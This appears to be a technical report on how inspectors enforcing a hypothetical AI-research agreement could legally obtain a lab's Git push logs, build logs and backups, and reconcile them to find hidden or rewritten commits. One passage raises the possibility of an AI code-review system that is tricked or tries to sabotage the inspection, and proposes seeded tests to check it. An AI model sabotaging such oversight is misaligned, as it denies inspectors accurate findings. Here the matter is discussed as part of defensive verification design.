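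One company can therefore control many copies of a repository. GitHub keeps five replicas of most repositories, two of them in Microsoft's Azure cloud data centres, according to ServerNews' *GitHub перевела 99,99999 % репозиториев в облако Azure*. But GitHub controls all five, and Microsoft owns GitHub. The monitoring company Datadog describes its internal Git mirrors as independent, and they can work without one another, but Datadog runs them all.

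If a lab streams its audit log to outside storage, the copy will repeat any error in the original, such as a false account name. A CI vendor's log is better evidence of a push because the vendor's own machine downloaded the commit. That log still isn't fully independent, since the code host specified which commit to fetch.

Ownership connects labs less directly to the companies that hold their records. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI in March 2026, according to TechRadar's *GitHub reliability failures prompt OpenAI to explore internal alternative*, and close to a quarter in November, according to NDTV Profit's *Taking On Microsoft’s GitHub*. Microsoft would lose money if an inspector found that OpenAI had broken an agreement. GitHub has been part of Microsoft's CoreAI group since 2025, according to OSnews' *GitHub becomes part of Microsoft’s “AI” organisation*. Google, whose database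 Anthropic uses, has invested in Anthropic and competes with it.

GitHub and Google are unlikely to falsify a record. Both have many other customers who would leave if they did, and their systems write most log entries automatically, long before anyone has a reason to change them. The more realistic risk is that a vendor with an interest in the outcome deletes old records on schedule when it could have preserved them, or takes a long time to answer a request. A rival with the opposite interest might be too quick to interpret an ambiguous record against the lab.

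Such conflicts may become more common as AI companies start to offer code hosting. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI is considering how to sell Pando to customers, and that Cursor, a coding company owned by SpaceX, released its own alternative to GitHub in August. SpaceX also develops the Grok models. If AI companies start to use each other's code hosts, an inspector checking one lab may have to get its push records from another, which could itself be under inspection.

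## How an inspector could obtain the records

An inspector needs a legal right to see each of these records. No international agreement restricting AI research was in force as of November 2026, so that right would have to come from laws with other purposes, mainly criminal investigation.

In their draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher and three colleagues expect verification to need a mix of existing and new powers. They acknowledge that the political will for the full agreement doesn't exist yet, and suggest that countries begin with transparency measures. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can limit frontier AI development in ways that allow verification and independent audits.

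### Recordkeeping, auditors and warrants

Scher catalogues 28 ways to verify restrictions on AI research. Eight are for finding covert projects, twelve for monitoring organisations that have declared themselves to the inspectors, five for checking how AI chips are used, and three for preventing the spread of AI systems and methods. Three of the 28 bear most directly on access to a lab's records:

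| Mechanism | What it involves | Intended target | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordkeeping and disclosure on request | The organisation records its code changes, computing workloads and meetings, and gives inspectors the records they select | Declared organisations | Declarations and record access under the Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Auditors | Full-time auditors from the inspecting body work inside the organisation | Declared organisations | US nuclear regulators, who have had resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978 |
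| International search warrants | Inspectors search buildings, files and computers | Covert projects | Short-notice "challenge" inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which no country has yet used |

Scher thinks recordkeeping would be easier to introduce than auditors, and probably more acceptable to labs, but would give weaker evidence. In an informal ranking by costs and benefits, auditors come second and recordkeeping tenth among the twelve mechanisms for declared organisations. A likely reason is that the lab writes the records and answers the requests itself, whereas an auditor on site may notice unrecorded work.

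Scher suggests comparing the records with things inspectors can check themselves, such as product releases. Records from an outside code host or CI vendor could serve the same purpose, and would make recordkeeping stronger evidence than if all the records came from the lab.

A declared lab has accepted monitoring, so an inspector shouldn't normally need a warrant there. But the lab might refuse a request, or the inspector might suspect it has an undeclared second code host. For such cases, Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve the search.

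### Preserving records before they expire

Some records expire within days, so the inspector should have them preserved before any dispute over who may read them. In the United States, a government agency can do this without going to court. The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* (section 2703) requires providers of communication and remote computing services to preserve existing records at an agency's request. Providers must keep the records for 90 days, and for another 90 if the agency renews its request. USENIX's *§ 2703(f) Requests to Preserve* notes that a request doesn't cover future records, and that the agency must still meet the usual legal standards to see the saved records.

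Suppose a US agency asks GitHub to preserve its records on 1 June 2026, the day the inspector arrives at mchen's lab. The build log for d05e would otherwise expire around 9 June. The request would preserve it until 30 August, or until 28 November if renewed. The request would not cover a build that runs on 2 June, so the agency would have to send another. GitHub's audit log keeps Git events for seven days, so the agency would have to send a request at least once a week to preserve the record of every push.

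Under GitHub's *Guidelines for Legal Requests of User Data* and GitLab's *Guidelines for Law Enforcement Requests*, the companies preserve data only for US law enforcement agencies conducting official criminal investigations. GitLab's policy is to delete the preserved data after 90 days unless the agency has asked for an extension or served a legal order. GitLab may send a reminder but doesn't promise one, so an agency that forgets the date can lose the data.

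Under the U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*, an agency that has a subpoena or court order for stored contents can also require the provider to make a backup copy within two business days, before the customer learns of the request.

The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, objects that investigators routinely use preservation requests to make companies copy huge numbers of private accounts in case they need them later. It argues that the US Constitution allows seizure without a warrant only with probable cause and a real risk that someone will destroy the evidence. It adds that investigators often take much longer than 90 days to get a warrant, if they get one at all. An inspector who used these requests for routine checks, with no suspicion of a crime, would be open to the same objection.

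### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

A court can also order a company to preserve its records, including future ones. On 13 May 2025, in The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted from then on. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the order. Until then, OpenAI had deleted temporary chats and the output it produced for paying API customers after 30 days.

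The duty lasted four and a half months. The two sides agreed to end it in the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the duty expired on 26 September, although the newspaper still wanted OpenAI to keep certain data from April to September.

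The case shows that a court can suspend a large AI company's deletion schedule at short notice, but also that the parties may later dispute whether the company complied. *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* (Moreno, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of deleting conversation logs. OpenAI denied violating the order, according to *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026). An inspector can reduce the risk of such a dispute by asking the lab, within days of a preservation notice, to show that the named records still exist and that someone can open them.

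A notice to a lab could also be much narrower than this order. It could name the repositories and the types of record, and begin with those that expire soonest:

| Record | How long it lasts by default | What the lab has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot session data on GitHub | 48 hours | Save it, and stream new data to outside storage |
| Git events in the audit log of GitHub's cloud service | 7 days | Export them, and turn on streaming |
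| Unreachable commits on the lab's own GitLab server or mirrors | About 2 weeks | Suspend housekeeping |
| Daily backups, on the schedule described earlier | 2 weeks | Take the existing copies out of rotation |
| Build logs on GitHub | 90 days | Download them |
| Other entries in GitHub's cloud audit log | 180 days | Export them |

### Getting records through the lab

The lab is usually the quickest source because it can access almost all the records its vendors hold for it. It can export them itself or authorise each vendor to send them directly to the inspector.

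A lab can authorise a vendor to give records directly to inspectors, which has the advantage that the lab doesn't handle them. GitHub says it will give private account information to an organisation's owner, or to someone the owner names in writing, once it has confirmed the owner's identity. US law also allows an agency to obtain a provider's records about a customer with that customer's consent. An agreement could require every declared lab to sign such consents in advance, to avoid negotiating them during an inspection. GitHub doesn't say whether "private account information" includes push records, so inspectors would need to agree with each vendor beforehand on which records it would release.

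An export is simpler but gives the lab more control over what the inspector sees. In the Times lawsuit, the publishers had asked for 120 million ChatGPT logs and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to search those 20 million by keyword and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' works. The court refused and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, partly because conversations without any copied text could still be relevant to OpenAI's defence (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*).

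An inspector should ask for records by system and date, such as "all pushes to these six repositories in March", rather than for "all records of restricted research", which would let the lab decide what counts as restricted. It also helps to watch an administrator run the export, because a wrong filter or time zone can silently leave out part of a day.

The lab could also certify that an export is complete. Scher describes a similar arrangement in which five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that the organisation isn't doing restricted research. It is modelled on an American law that requires chief executives to certify financial reports personally, with criminal penalties for false statements. Scher considers such statements inexpensive but useless against a highly competent adversary. Still, an engineer who must certify that an export is complete has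 a personal reason to ask colleagues about any repository that seems to be missing.

Some labs run their own code servers, so an inspector has to get the push log from those labs directly. GitLab, for example, says it can't answer requests about servers that customers run themselves, because it has no access to them.

### Ordering a vendor to disclose records

If the lab refuses, or the inspector doesn't want it to know about the request, the government may try to order the vendor to disclose the records. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act, which includes section 2703, limits such orders. The more private the information, the more the government has to show. GitHub's policy follows the same pattern:

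| Legal process | What the government needs | What GitHub may release |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena or civil investigative demand | An official civil or criminal investigation | The account owner's name and email address, billing details, and the IP address used at a stated time |
| Court order | Specific facts showing that the information is relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation | All of the above, plus access logs and repository settings |
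| Search warrant | Probable cause | All of the above, plus private code, issues, and contribution and collaboration records |

In some situations the statute lets agencies obtain stored contents with a subpoena or court order if they notify the customer first. But GitHub and GitLab require a warrant for anything in a private repository. A 2010 US appeals court ruling that required a warrant for the contents of emails supports their position.

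GitHub doesn't say which category push records belong to. It releases contribution and collaboration records for private repositories only with a warrant, so the inspector would probably also need one to get the entry for mchen's force push, even though the entry contains two hashes and no code. With a court order, the inspector might get an access log showing that mchen connected at 16:40, but not the hashes d05e and 9b37.

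Private parties in a lawsuit have less access than the government. The Act forbids the providers it covers from disclosing the contents of communications except in listed circumstances, and a civil subpoena isn't one of them. But the Act covers only communication and computing services. A company that stores backup tapes in a warehouse is probably not covered, so an ordinary subpoena may be enough to get a tape from it.

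A few practical details could also delay an inspector:

- GitHub and GitLab both notify the customer unless a law or court order forbids it. GitLab does so at least seven days before it releases anything.
- GitHub asks for at least two weeks to look into a request.
- GitLab may object to a request that goes back more than a year.
- GitHub wants the names of the repositories, and GitLab won't accept a person's name without another identifier, such as a username or email address.

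The provider notifies customers before disclosing their records, so a preservation request should come before the order itself. Otherwise a lab user with write access could delete a build log in the week between the notice and the disclosure. An inspector looking for an undeclared repository may not know what name to give in the request. Billing details, which need only a subpoena, may at least show that the lab pays for an account it didn't mention.

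### Records in other countries

An inspector may work for one country, check a lab in a second and need records from a vendor in a third. The usual route is a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which one government asks another to obtain evidence for it. GitHub refers foreign governments to the US Department of Justice, which checks whether the request meets American legal standards. If it does, GitHub receives a subpoena, order or warrant and treats it like a domestic one. Such requests often take months, and a build log kept only for the default retention period may be deleted before they finish.

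The CLOUD Act, a US law from 2018, makes some of these requests unnecessary. It requires providers under US jurisdiction to disclose data they control, wherever they store it. An American warrant could reach a build log that an American vendor keeps in Ireland. The provider can ask a court to cancel or change the order if it believes that the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States, and that disclosure could break the law of a country with which the United States has a special agreement. It normally has 14 days to ask. While the court decides, the provider has to preserve the data but usually doesn't have to hand it over.

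The special agreements also let foreign authorities send orders directly to American providers. Britain and Australia each have one with the United States. But the agreements cover only serious crime, and foreign authorities can't use them to target Americans or American companies, so Britain couldn't use its agreement to obtain a US lab's push records from GitHub.

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation has applied since 18 August 2026. It lets a prosecutor or judge in one EU country order data directly from a provider that offers services in the EU, even if the provider stores the data elsewhere. The provider normally has ten days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency. The authorities can also order it to preserve data for 60 days and can extend this by 30 days.

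The regulation applies only to criminal proceedings. For message contents, stored files and most activity data, the suspected crime must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. Countries that wanted to use it against restricted research would first have to make such research a fairly serious crime. The authorities must also usually send the order to the company that decides how the data is used, which for a lab's private repository could well be the lab. They can send it to that company's supplier only if they can't identify the company or if asking it might harm the investigation.

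Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. A company that breaks this rule can be fined up to five million yuan in serious cases and may have to suspend its business. It is unclear whether an international inspection body would count as a foreign law enforcement agency.

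Suppose a lab in Shanghai keeps its code on its own server and uses an American company's experiment tracker. With a warrant, US authorities could obtain the tracker's records of the lab's runs, including the commit hash and perhaps a patch of uncommitted changes. They could not lawfully obtain the matching commit from the lab unless the Chinese authorities agreed. If China joined an agreement, it could give that approval in advance for a fixed list of records. The Chinese provision that requires approval also provides for requests under treaties, so this might not require a change in the law.

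### What the EU AI Act reaches

The closest existing powers to those an inspector would need are in the EU AI Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use them on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots.

Article 91 lets the Commission ask a provider for the technical documentation that the Act requires, which covers a model's design, training process and computing use. The Commission can also ask for any other information it needs to assess whether the provider has complied with the Act. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, and a false or incomplete answer can lead to a fine.

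Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model if the documents aren't enough to assess compliance, or if it wants to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU. The Commission may appoint outside experts and can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

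Suppose mchen's lab used the training script in b72c for a model it now sells in Europe. The Commission might be able to ask for that version of the script to check the lab's account of how it trained the model. Neither article mentions repository history, so the lab could argue that the current code is enough. The Commission would then have to explain why it needed the replaced commits. A push record showing that someone had rewritten the branch after the training run would support its request.

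If the lab used b72c only for an internal experiment, the Act probably doesn't apply. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, the same work that restrictions on AI research would cover. Articles 91 and 92 are also addressed to the model's provider, so they give the Commission no power over the lab's code host or CI vendor.

The Commission also could not simply forward what it found to an international inspector. Article 78 protects trade secrets and source code, and lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under an arrangement that keeps it confidential.

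### Why routine inspections would need new law

Whether an inspector's existing powers are enough to obtain the records depends on the reason for the inspection. An inspector might visit mchen's lab because a former employee has reported a forbidden experiment, or might be making a yearly check when nobody suspects anything.

Scher expects that an agreement would make restricted research a crime, possibly with prison sentences. In a country where it is a crime, the first inspection could rely largely on existing law. American investigators could have GitHub preserve the records, persuade a judge there is probable cause, and obtain the code with a warrant.

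The second inspection could use almost none of these powers, because it does not involve a suspected crime. In both cases, a foreign or international body would have to work through an American agency, because section 2703 gives its powers to "governmental entities", which the Act defines as American federal, state and local agencies. The body would also need permission to see what the agency found.

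Routine inspections would therefore need new national laws, which would have to:

- require labs to keep listed records for a fixed period
- let inspectors demand those records without suspecting a violation
- require vendors to disclose them, and exempt the vendors from laws that would otherwise forbid it
- let national authorities pass the records to international inspectors

When the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress set a precedent by passing a law to admit the convention's inspectors to private companies. The government first asks the site's owner for consent. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government can apply for an administrative warrant, which doesn't require evidence of a crime. If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, which another country requests because it suspects a violation, the government needs a criminal warrant based on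 probable cause. A law on AI inspections could make the same distinction between the yearly check and an inspection prompted by the former employee's report.

### Undertakings from outside record holders

Financial regulators already have rules for records that a regulated company keeps on someone else's computers. Rule 17a-4 of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers to keep certain business records, usually for three or six years. If an outside company stores the records, that company must file a signed undertaking with the SEC.

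In the traditional version, the outside company accepts that the records belong to the broker. It promises to let the SEC's representatives examine them during business hours and to supply complete, current copies promptly. The SEC can therefore see the records without a warrant and without relying on the broker to pass them on.

Cloud providers found this hard to sign, partly because a customer's data may be encrypted with a key the provider doesn't have. In 2022 the SEC added an alternative for brokers that can reach their records without the provider's help. The provider then promises to do what it can to help the SEC examine, download or transfer the records, and not to obstruct the SEC.

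A similar rule could bar a declared lab from using any code host, CI service or experiment tracker that hadn't signed an undertaking. The rule would bind the lab, not the vendor, so it could work even for a foreign vendor that no inspector has power over. A vendor that refused to sign would lose the lab as a customer. The undertaking would also serve as the lab's advance consent to disclosure. It would still have to comply with the law of the country where the vendor stores the data, so it couldn't override Article 36 in China.

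A lab could avoid all outside undertakings by hosting everything itself. Under Rule 17a-4, a broker that keeps electronic records, whoever hosts them, must have either a senior executive or an independent third party who can access the records and promises to supply them to the SEC if the broker doesn't. An agreement could require a lab with its own code host to use a third party. That firm would have a working login to the push log and the backups, and the inspector could turn to it if the lab stopped cooperating.

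The rule also requires a broker's electronic system either to prevent anyone from altering or deleting a record during the retention period, or to keep a time-stamped trail of every change from which the original can be recreated. Under the second option, a lab could still let developers force-push, but it would have to record who replaced d05e and when, and be able to produce d05e until the retention period ended. This would suit software development better than a ban on rewriting.

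The model depends on the SEC's power over brokers, which must register with it to do business. AI labs currently need no comparable licence, so an agreement would have to create some penalty for labs that use a vendor that has not given an undertaking.

### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets international inspectors visit military sites and private chemical plants. Member countries declare their relevant activities to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors check the declarations. The convention's Verification Annex gives the inspectors a general right to examine documents and records they consider relevant to their task. At plants making certain widely used industrial chemicals, however, they may see records only if they and the host country agree that access would help.

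An agreement on AI research could use a similar scale. Inspectors might have a right to all push records from a declared lab's research repositories, but need the lab's consent to see the push records of a team that only maintains the company's website.

In a challenge inspection, the host country can't refuse entry but can protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. The convention calls this managed access and lists measures that the host may take. Many of them have an equivalent for repositories:

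| Measure in the convention | Possible equivalent for a lab's records |
|---|---|
| Removing sensitive papers and covering equipment | Hiding employees' names and the code of unrelated products |
| Testing samples only for the presence or absence of relevant chemicals | Reporting only whether a repository contains a given commit hash or a forbidden method |
| Letting inspectors choose a number of buildings at random | Letting inspectors choose a number of repositories or commits at random |
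| In exceptional cases, admitting only individual inspectors to part of a site | Letting one named inspector read the most sensitive repository |

A country that uses these measures must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has covered isn't connected with the suspected violation. If a lab had the same duty, it couldn't withhold a repository merely by calling it a trade secret.

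The convention's timetable would be too slow for digital records. A country can receive as little as 12 hours' notice before a challenge inspection team arrives, and it then has up to 108 hours to let the team into the site, for a total of five days. A chemical plant is hard to clean in that time, but Copilot session data that nobody had saved would be gone after two days, and the audit log would lose its oldest Git events every day.

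For physical sites, the convention partly solves this by requiring the host to start recording departing vehicles no later than 12 hours after the team arrives. An agreement on AI research could require the lab to suspend all deletion as soon as it receives notice, and to log any deletion that still happens.

No country has ever requested a challenge inspection, so the procedure is untested. If an agreement relied only on an equivalent procedure, governments might be reluctant to use it because they would have to make an accusation. Routine record checks avoid this political difficulty because no government has to accuse another.

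### Protecting secrets and personal data

Labs have strong reasons to resist such inspections. A training script may be worth a great deal to a competitor, and an inspection body with copies of several labs' code would attract spies. Governments would worry too. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that increasing assurance may expose strategically valuable information, while limiting that exposure leaves more doubt. It cites the 1963 negotiations over nuclear tests, in which the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. They failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

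Better analysis doesn't remove this conflict. The same article notes that AI tools can help inspectors both detect violations and infer things they weren't supposed to learn. An inspector with a year of push times and branch names might work out when a lab plans to release its next model.

The least revealing safeguard is to disclose only hashes and related details. For mchen's force push, the lab could hand over the commit objects for b72c, c48d and d05e and their replacements, but no files. The inspector could then confirm that the old chain ends in d05e and, from the matching tree hashes, that the rewrite changed no files.

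If the tree hashes had differed, the inspector would have needed to see the files. Hashes can also reveal some information about files, because Git doesn't mix a random number into them. Someone with a leaked copy of a file could compute its blob hash and check whether it appears in a list from the lab. The lab should therefore leave blob hashes out of any list it provides unless the inspector needs them.

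When the inspector has to read code, the lab can provide a room with a computer that isn't connected to any network, and the inspector can leave with written findings but no copies. This protects the code well but is slow. At Anthropic's rate of more than 30,000 merged changes a day, spending five minutes on each would take over 300 full-time inspectors. On-site reading is practical for a sample, or for a few commits that the inspector has identified from another record.

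Automated review could cover the rest. Scher ranks it first among the mechanisms for declared organisations and suggests that an AI system could screen code, experiment logs and research documents, then report only findings about compliance. It might report that a file contains a new training algorithm, for example, without describing the algorithm. Scher sees difficulties in verifying that the right review takes place every time and in ensuring that the AI system is competent, hard to trick and not trying to sabotage the inspection.

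Inspectors could partly address the first difficulty by having the system list the hash of every commit it reviewed, then checking the list against the push records. For the second, they could add known examples of restricted research to the material and see whether the system finds them.

Personal data needs separate protection, since push records show when named employees worked and from which IP address. In the Times lawsuit, the judge accepted that ChatGPT users had sincere privacy interests but found three safeguards sufficient: a sample of 20 million logs out of tens of billions, the removal of identifying details, and a court order limiting how the parties could use the material. The lab could similarly replace each name in the push records with a fixed code. The inspector could still see, for example, that the same person had made four force pushes, and could ask for the name if there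 was reason to interview them.

The duty to erase personal data is harder to reconcile with a duty to preserve records. The EU's data protection law gives people a right to have their data deleted in many situations. That right doesn't apply when EU or national law requires a company to keep the data, but an inspector's request wouldn't meet this condition by itself. EU countries would have to write the preservation duty into national or EU law.

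Even then, a lab shouldn't have to spend years keeping a file like the phone numbers in the earlier example. It could move the file to storage that its own staff can't open and leave it there until an official from the national data protection authority has checked the contents and approved the deletion.

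## How to reconcile the records with the repository

An inspector who has obtained push records, build logs and backups must compare them with the repository the lab presents. This comparison, called reconciliation, produces a list of commits that appear in the records but not in the repository. Most of them will have an ordinary explanation, and the inspector aims to reduce the list to the few that somebody at the lab has to explain in person.

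### The procedure

1. Convert all times to UTC, give each repository a single name and remove duplicate records.
2. Put the pushes to each ref in order. Check that the hash after each push equals the hash before the next, and that the hash after the last push equals the ref's present tip.
3. For each push, check whether the old commit is an ancestor of the new one. If it isn't, note a rewrite.
4. Collect every commit hash in the push, review, build, artifact and experiment records.
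5. List the hashes that no current branch or tag leads to.
6. Look for the content of those commits in the server's hidden refs and unreachable objects, then in clones, mirrors and backups. Recompute each hash to confirm that the copy is genuine.
7. Compare the changes in the recovered commits with later commits.
8. Classify each missing commit as squashed, rebased, on a deleted branch, expired or unexplained.
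9. Ask the lab about the unexplained ones, and test its answers against records it doesn't control.

Steps 4 and 5 amount to one calculation with sets:

missing = (push ∪ review ∪ build ∪ artifact ∪ experiment) − repository

A program can do most of this quickly, even for a million hashes. People will probably spend most of their time on the first step, where the data is messy, and on the last step.

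Rapaport and colleagues built GitHistorian, a tool that automates part of the work for public code. It looks up a repository in a database of alterations from Software Heritage and prints the branch, the missing commit and the kind of change. To do the same for private code, a lab would need to build a similar database from its backups.

### Making the records comparable

Different systems record times in different zones, and their clocks drift. An inspector can measure the drift using events that two systems recorded. Suppose the code host logs a push at 14:05:00, and the CI vendor logs the start of the resulting build at 14:03:10. A build can't start before the push that triggers it, so the vendor's clock must be at least 110 seconds behind the code host's. If other evidence shows that builds normally start ten seconds after a push, the difference between the clocks is about two minutes.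 Times exported in local time can also be ambiguous, because one hour occurs twice when the clocks go back in autumn.

If a repository was renamed in April, a search for its new name misses every record from before then. A single name can also refer to two unrelated repositories, if someone deleted the first and reused its name. GitHub and GitLab give each repository a numeric ID that stays the same after a rename, so the inspector should match on the ID wherever a record includes it.

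Some hashes in the logs need attention before the comparison:

- Many programs print only the first seven or eight characters. If two commits in the repository start with the same characters, the inspector has to keep both as candidates.
- The hash in a pull request build may belong to a temporary merge, so the inspector should look for the two commits that GitHub merged.
- Build logs also print the hashes of outside actions. Without a check on which repository each hash belongs to, a commit from tj-actions would look like a commit missing from the lab's code.

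If an audit log stream delivered one event twice, the inspector should delete the extra copy. But two builds of the same commit are separate events, and the second may show that someone went back to an old experiment. The inspector therefore keeps both builds in the list of events but counts the commit's hash once.

### Checking the chain of pushes

Every push to a branch should start at the commit where the previous one ended. The push log on a self-hosted GitHub server contains the hashes needed to check this. A site administrator can print the whole file from the command line, which is easier for a program to process than the web page.

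Suppose the inspector arrives at mchen's lab on 1 June and gets these invented entries for main:

| Push | Time (UTC) | Hash before | Hash after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 March, 09:01 | c48d | d05e |
| 2 (forced) | 12 March, 16:40 | d05e | 9b37 |
| 3 | 20 March, 11:15 | 9b37 | 3e8b |
| 4 | 2 April, 10:30 | 71c6 | a94f |
| 5 | 28 May, 15:20 | a94f | 0b5d |

The current tip of main is 0b5d, so the last entry matches the repository. The force push on 12 March doesn't break the chain, because it starts at d05e, where the previous push ended. Only the ancestor check in step 3 shows that it was a rewrite.

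The log is missing at least one change to main between the third and fourth pushes. Main was at 3e8b after the push of 20 March but at 71c6 just before the push of 2 April. The inspector next checks whether 3e8b is an ancestor of 71c6. If it is, the unrecorded change may only have added commits. If it isn't, someone rewrote main during those 13 days.

A break can have harmless causes. An administrator may have moved the branch directly on the server, which isn't a push, or restored the server from a backup. A merge made on the website may be in another record, such as the activity view. If the lab's other branches all have breaks in the same 13 days, the logging probably failed. If only main has one, the inspector should ask who had administrator access to the server at the time.

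An unbroken chain can still be incomplete. If someone pushed a commit and then moved the branch back, and both entries are missing, the hashes on either side of the gap still match. A careful edit to the log could also leave the chain unbroken. The nightly deposits described earlier would reveal an edit made after the deposit, and a CI vendor's log might contain the hash of the missing push.

### Comparing patches

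After recovering a missing commit, the inspector checks whether its changes are still in the repository under another hash. The quickest test is to compare tree hashes, which is enough to match b72c with e905.

When the surrounding files have also changed, tree hashes no longer match, but the inspector can use patch IDs, the hashes of changes described earlier. Patch IDs ignore line numbers, so a commit usually keeps its ID when a developer rebases it onto newer code. According to Git's documentation, two patches with the same ID are almost certainly the same. The `git patch-id` command prints each patch ID next to its commit hash, so an inspector can run it on both histories and match the two lists by patch ID.

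Matching a squashed commit to its drafts takes an extra step, because each ID covers one patch. The inspector first has to combine the drafts into a single patch by diffing the commit before the first draft against the last draft, and then look for a later commit with the same ID.

Comparing patch IDs can produce both false matches and missed matches. By default, Git ignores spaces and tabs when it computes the IDs. In Python, indentation decides which lines belong to a loop, so two patches with the same ID could produce programs that behave differently. An inspector checking Python code should use Git's option to keep whitespace when computing the IDs of both patches. A patch also normally includes a few unchanged lines around each edit. If a colleague has altered one of those lines, or the developer fixed a typo during the rebase, the IDs differ even though the work is essentially the same.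 Git's range-diff command can pair commits that are similar but not identical, and a person then has to judge the differences.

### Classifying the missing commits

The inspector can now assign each missing commit to a class:

| Class | Test | What the inspector still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Rebased | One later commit makes the same changes | Why the message or date changed, if it did |
| Squashed | One later commit makes the same changes as a series of drafts combined | Whether an early draft contained something that a later draft removed |
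| On a deleted branch | The content is available, and records show that someone deleted its branch | What the commit contains |
| Expired | Nobody has the content, but records show where the commit was, and a deletion schedule accounts for the loss | Whether that schedule applied at the time |
| Unexplained | None of the above | Everything |

The check in the squashed row is easy to skip. In the earlier optimiser example, the combined patch of the five drafts exactly matches the merged crash fix because the optimiser had been removed by the last draft. An inspector who stopped at that match would have explained all five missing hashes without noticing the research. Labelling a hash "squashed" explains why it is missing, but a person or program still has to read the drafts.

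"Expired" can also be a convenient answer, because it explains why nobody has a copy of the commit without explaining why the commit left the branch. A lab that says its GitLab server deleted a commit after two weeks should be able to show that housekeeping was running then and that other commits of the same age are gone too.

File names can help decide which missing commits to investigate first. Rapaport and colleagues found that rewrites in public code most often affected configuration and build files, such as package.json and Makefile. Missing commits that touch only such files can probably wait, while one that changes a training script should come first. This is only a rule of thumb, since a configuration file can also contain the settings of an experiment.

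### An example with 1,000 hashes

Suppose an outside CI vendor's logs for one repository contain 1,000 different commit hashes. The repository has 940 of them, so the inspector has 60 to explain.

The server's hidden refs still lead to commits for 45 of the 60 hashes, and patch comparison matches all 45 with later commits. Twelve each have a direct counterpart, so the inspector classifies them as rebased. The other 33 are drafts from nine squashed pull requests. An old backup contains ten more commits, on branches that developers have since deleted, which leaves five hashes unaccounted for.

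| Step | Hashes resolved | Hashes left |
|---|---|---|
| Look in the current repository | 940 | 60 |
| Compare patches with later commits | 45 | 15 |
| Search the backup | 10 | 5 |

Reporting this as a 99.5% pass would be a mistake. Five commits are enough to hold a complete small experiment, and someone still has to read the 43 recovered commits that were drafts or on deleted branches. The figure also covers only commits that CI built.

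The inspector has no code for the five builds, but the build logs give the time, branch, account and program output for each. Suppose three of them come from one branch on a single evening and their logs contain the names of optimiser tests, while the other two are isolated builds, months apart. Those three are the better place to start, because they look like one piece of work.

The inspector can name the three hashes and ask the lab what the commits contained, who worked on them, why the branch is gone and whether any copy exists. The inspector should also be able to test the answers. If the lab says it removed a leaked API key, the company that issued the key should have a record that someone revoked it around that time. If the lab says the work was a failed test of a published method, the experiment tracker may contain runs from that evening.

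### Checking a random sample

A program can look up every hash, so the inspector doesn't need to sample hashes. Sampling is useful for work that takes people time, such as reading drafts, restoring tapes or opening sealed records that a lab has deposited.

Suppose a lab has 10,000 records, 50 of which refer to missing commits, and the inspector checks 600 at random. The sample leaves out 94% of the records, so each of the 50 has a 94% chance of escaping. The chance that all of them escape is about 0.94^50, or 4.5%. The inspector therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. In general, for N records, m of them bad, and a sample of n:

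P ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^m

The method works much less well when there is little to find:

| Missing commits among 10,000 records | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 100 | About 300 |
| 50 | About 580 |
| 10 | About 2,600 |
| 5 | About 4,500 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

Sampling can therefore reveal a habit of removing commits, but will probably miss a single small experiment. If the 600 checks find nothing, the inspector can conclude that 50 or more missing commits are unlikely, but not that none are missing.

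The calculation also assumes that the inspector draws individual records. Drawing whole days is less reliable when the missing commits are clustered, even though a vendor can export a day's log in one go. Checking 22 days of a year covers about 6% of the records, the same share as before, but if all 50 missing commits date from a single day, the chance of picking that day is only 6%. Missing commits may also be concentrated in certain repositories, so an inspector should draw a larger share of the sample from research repositories than from the company website, and calculate the odds for each group separately.

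### Estimating how many pushes no record shows

Comparing two incomplete lists of the same events can give an estimate of how many events are missing from both. Ecologists use this method to estimate fish populations. They catch, mark and release some fish, then later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose the lab's push log has 900 pushes for a certain month and the CI vendor's records show 800, with 750 on both lists. The two lists together contain 900 + 800 − 750 = 950 different pushes. The push log includes 750 of the vendor's 800, or 93.75%. If it caught the same share of all pushes, the total is

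N ≈ (900 × 800) / 750 = 960

so about ten pushes are on neither list.

| | In the vendor's records | Not in the vendor's records |
|---|---|---|
| In the push log | 750 | 150 |
| Not in the push log | 50 | About 10 (estimated) |

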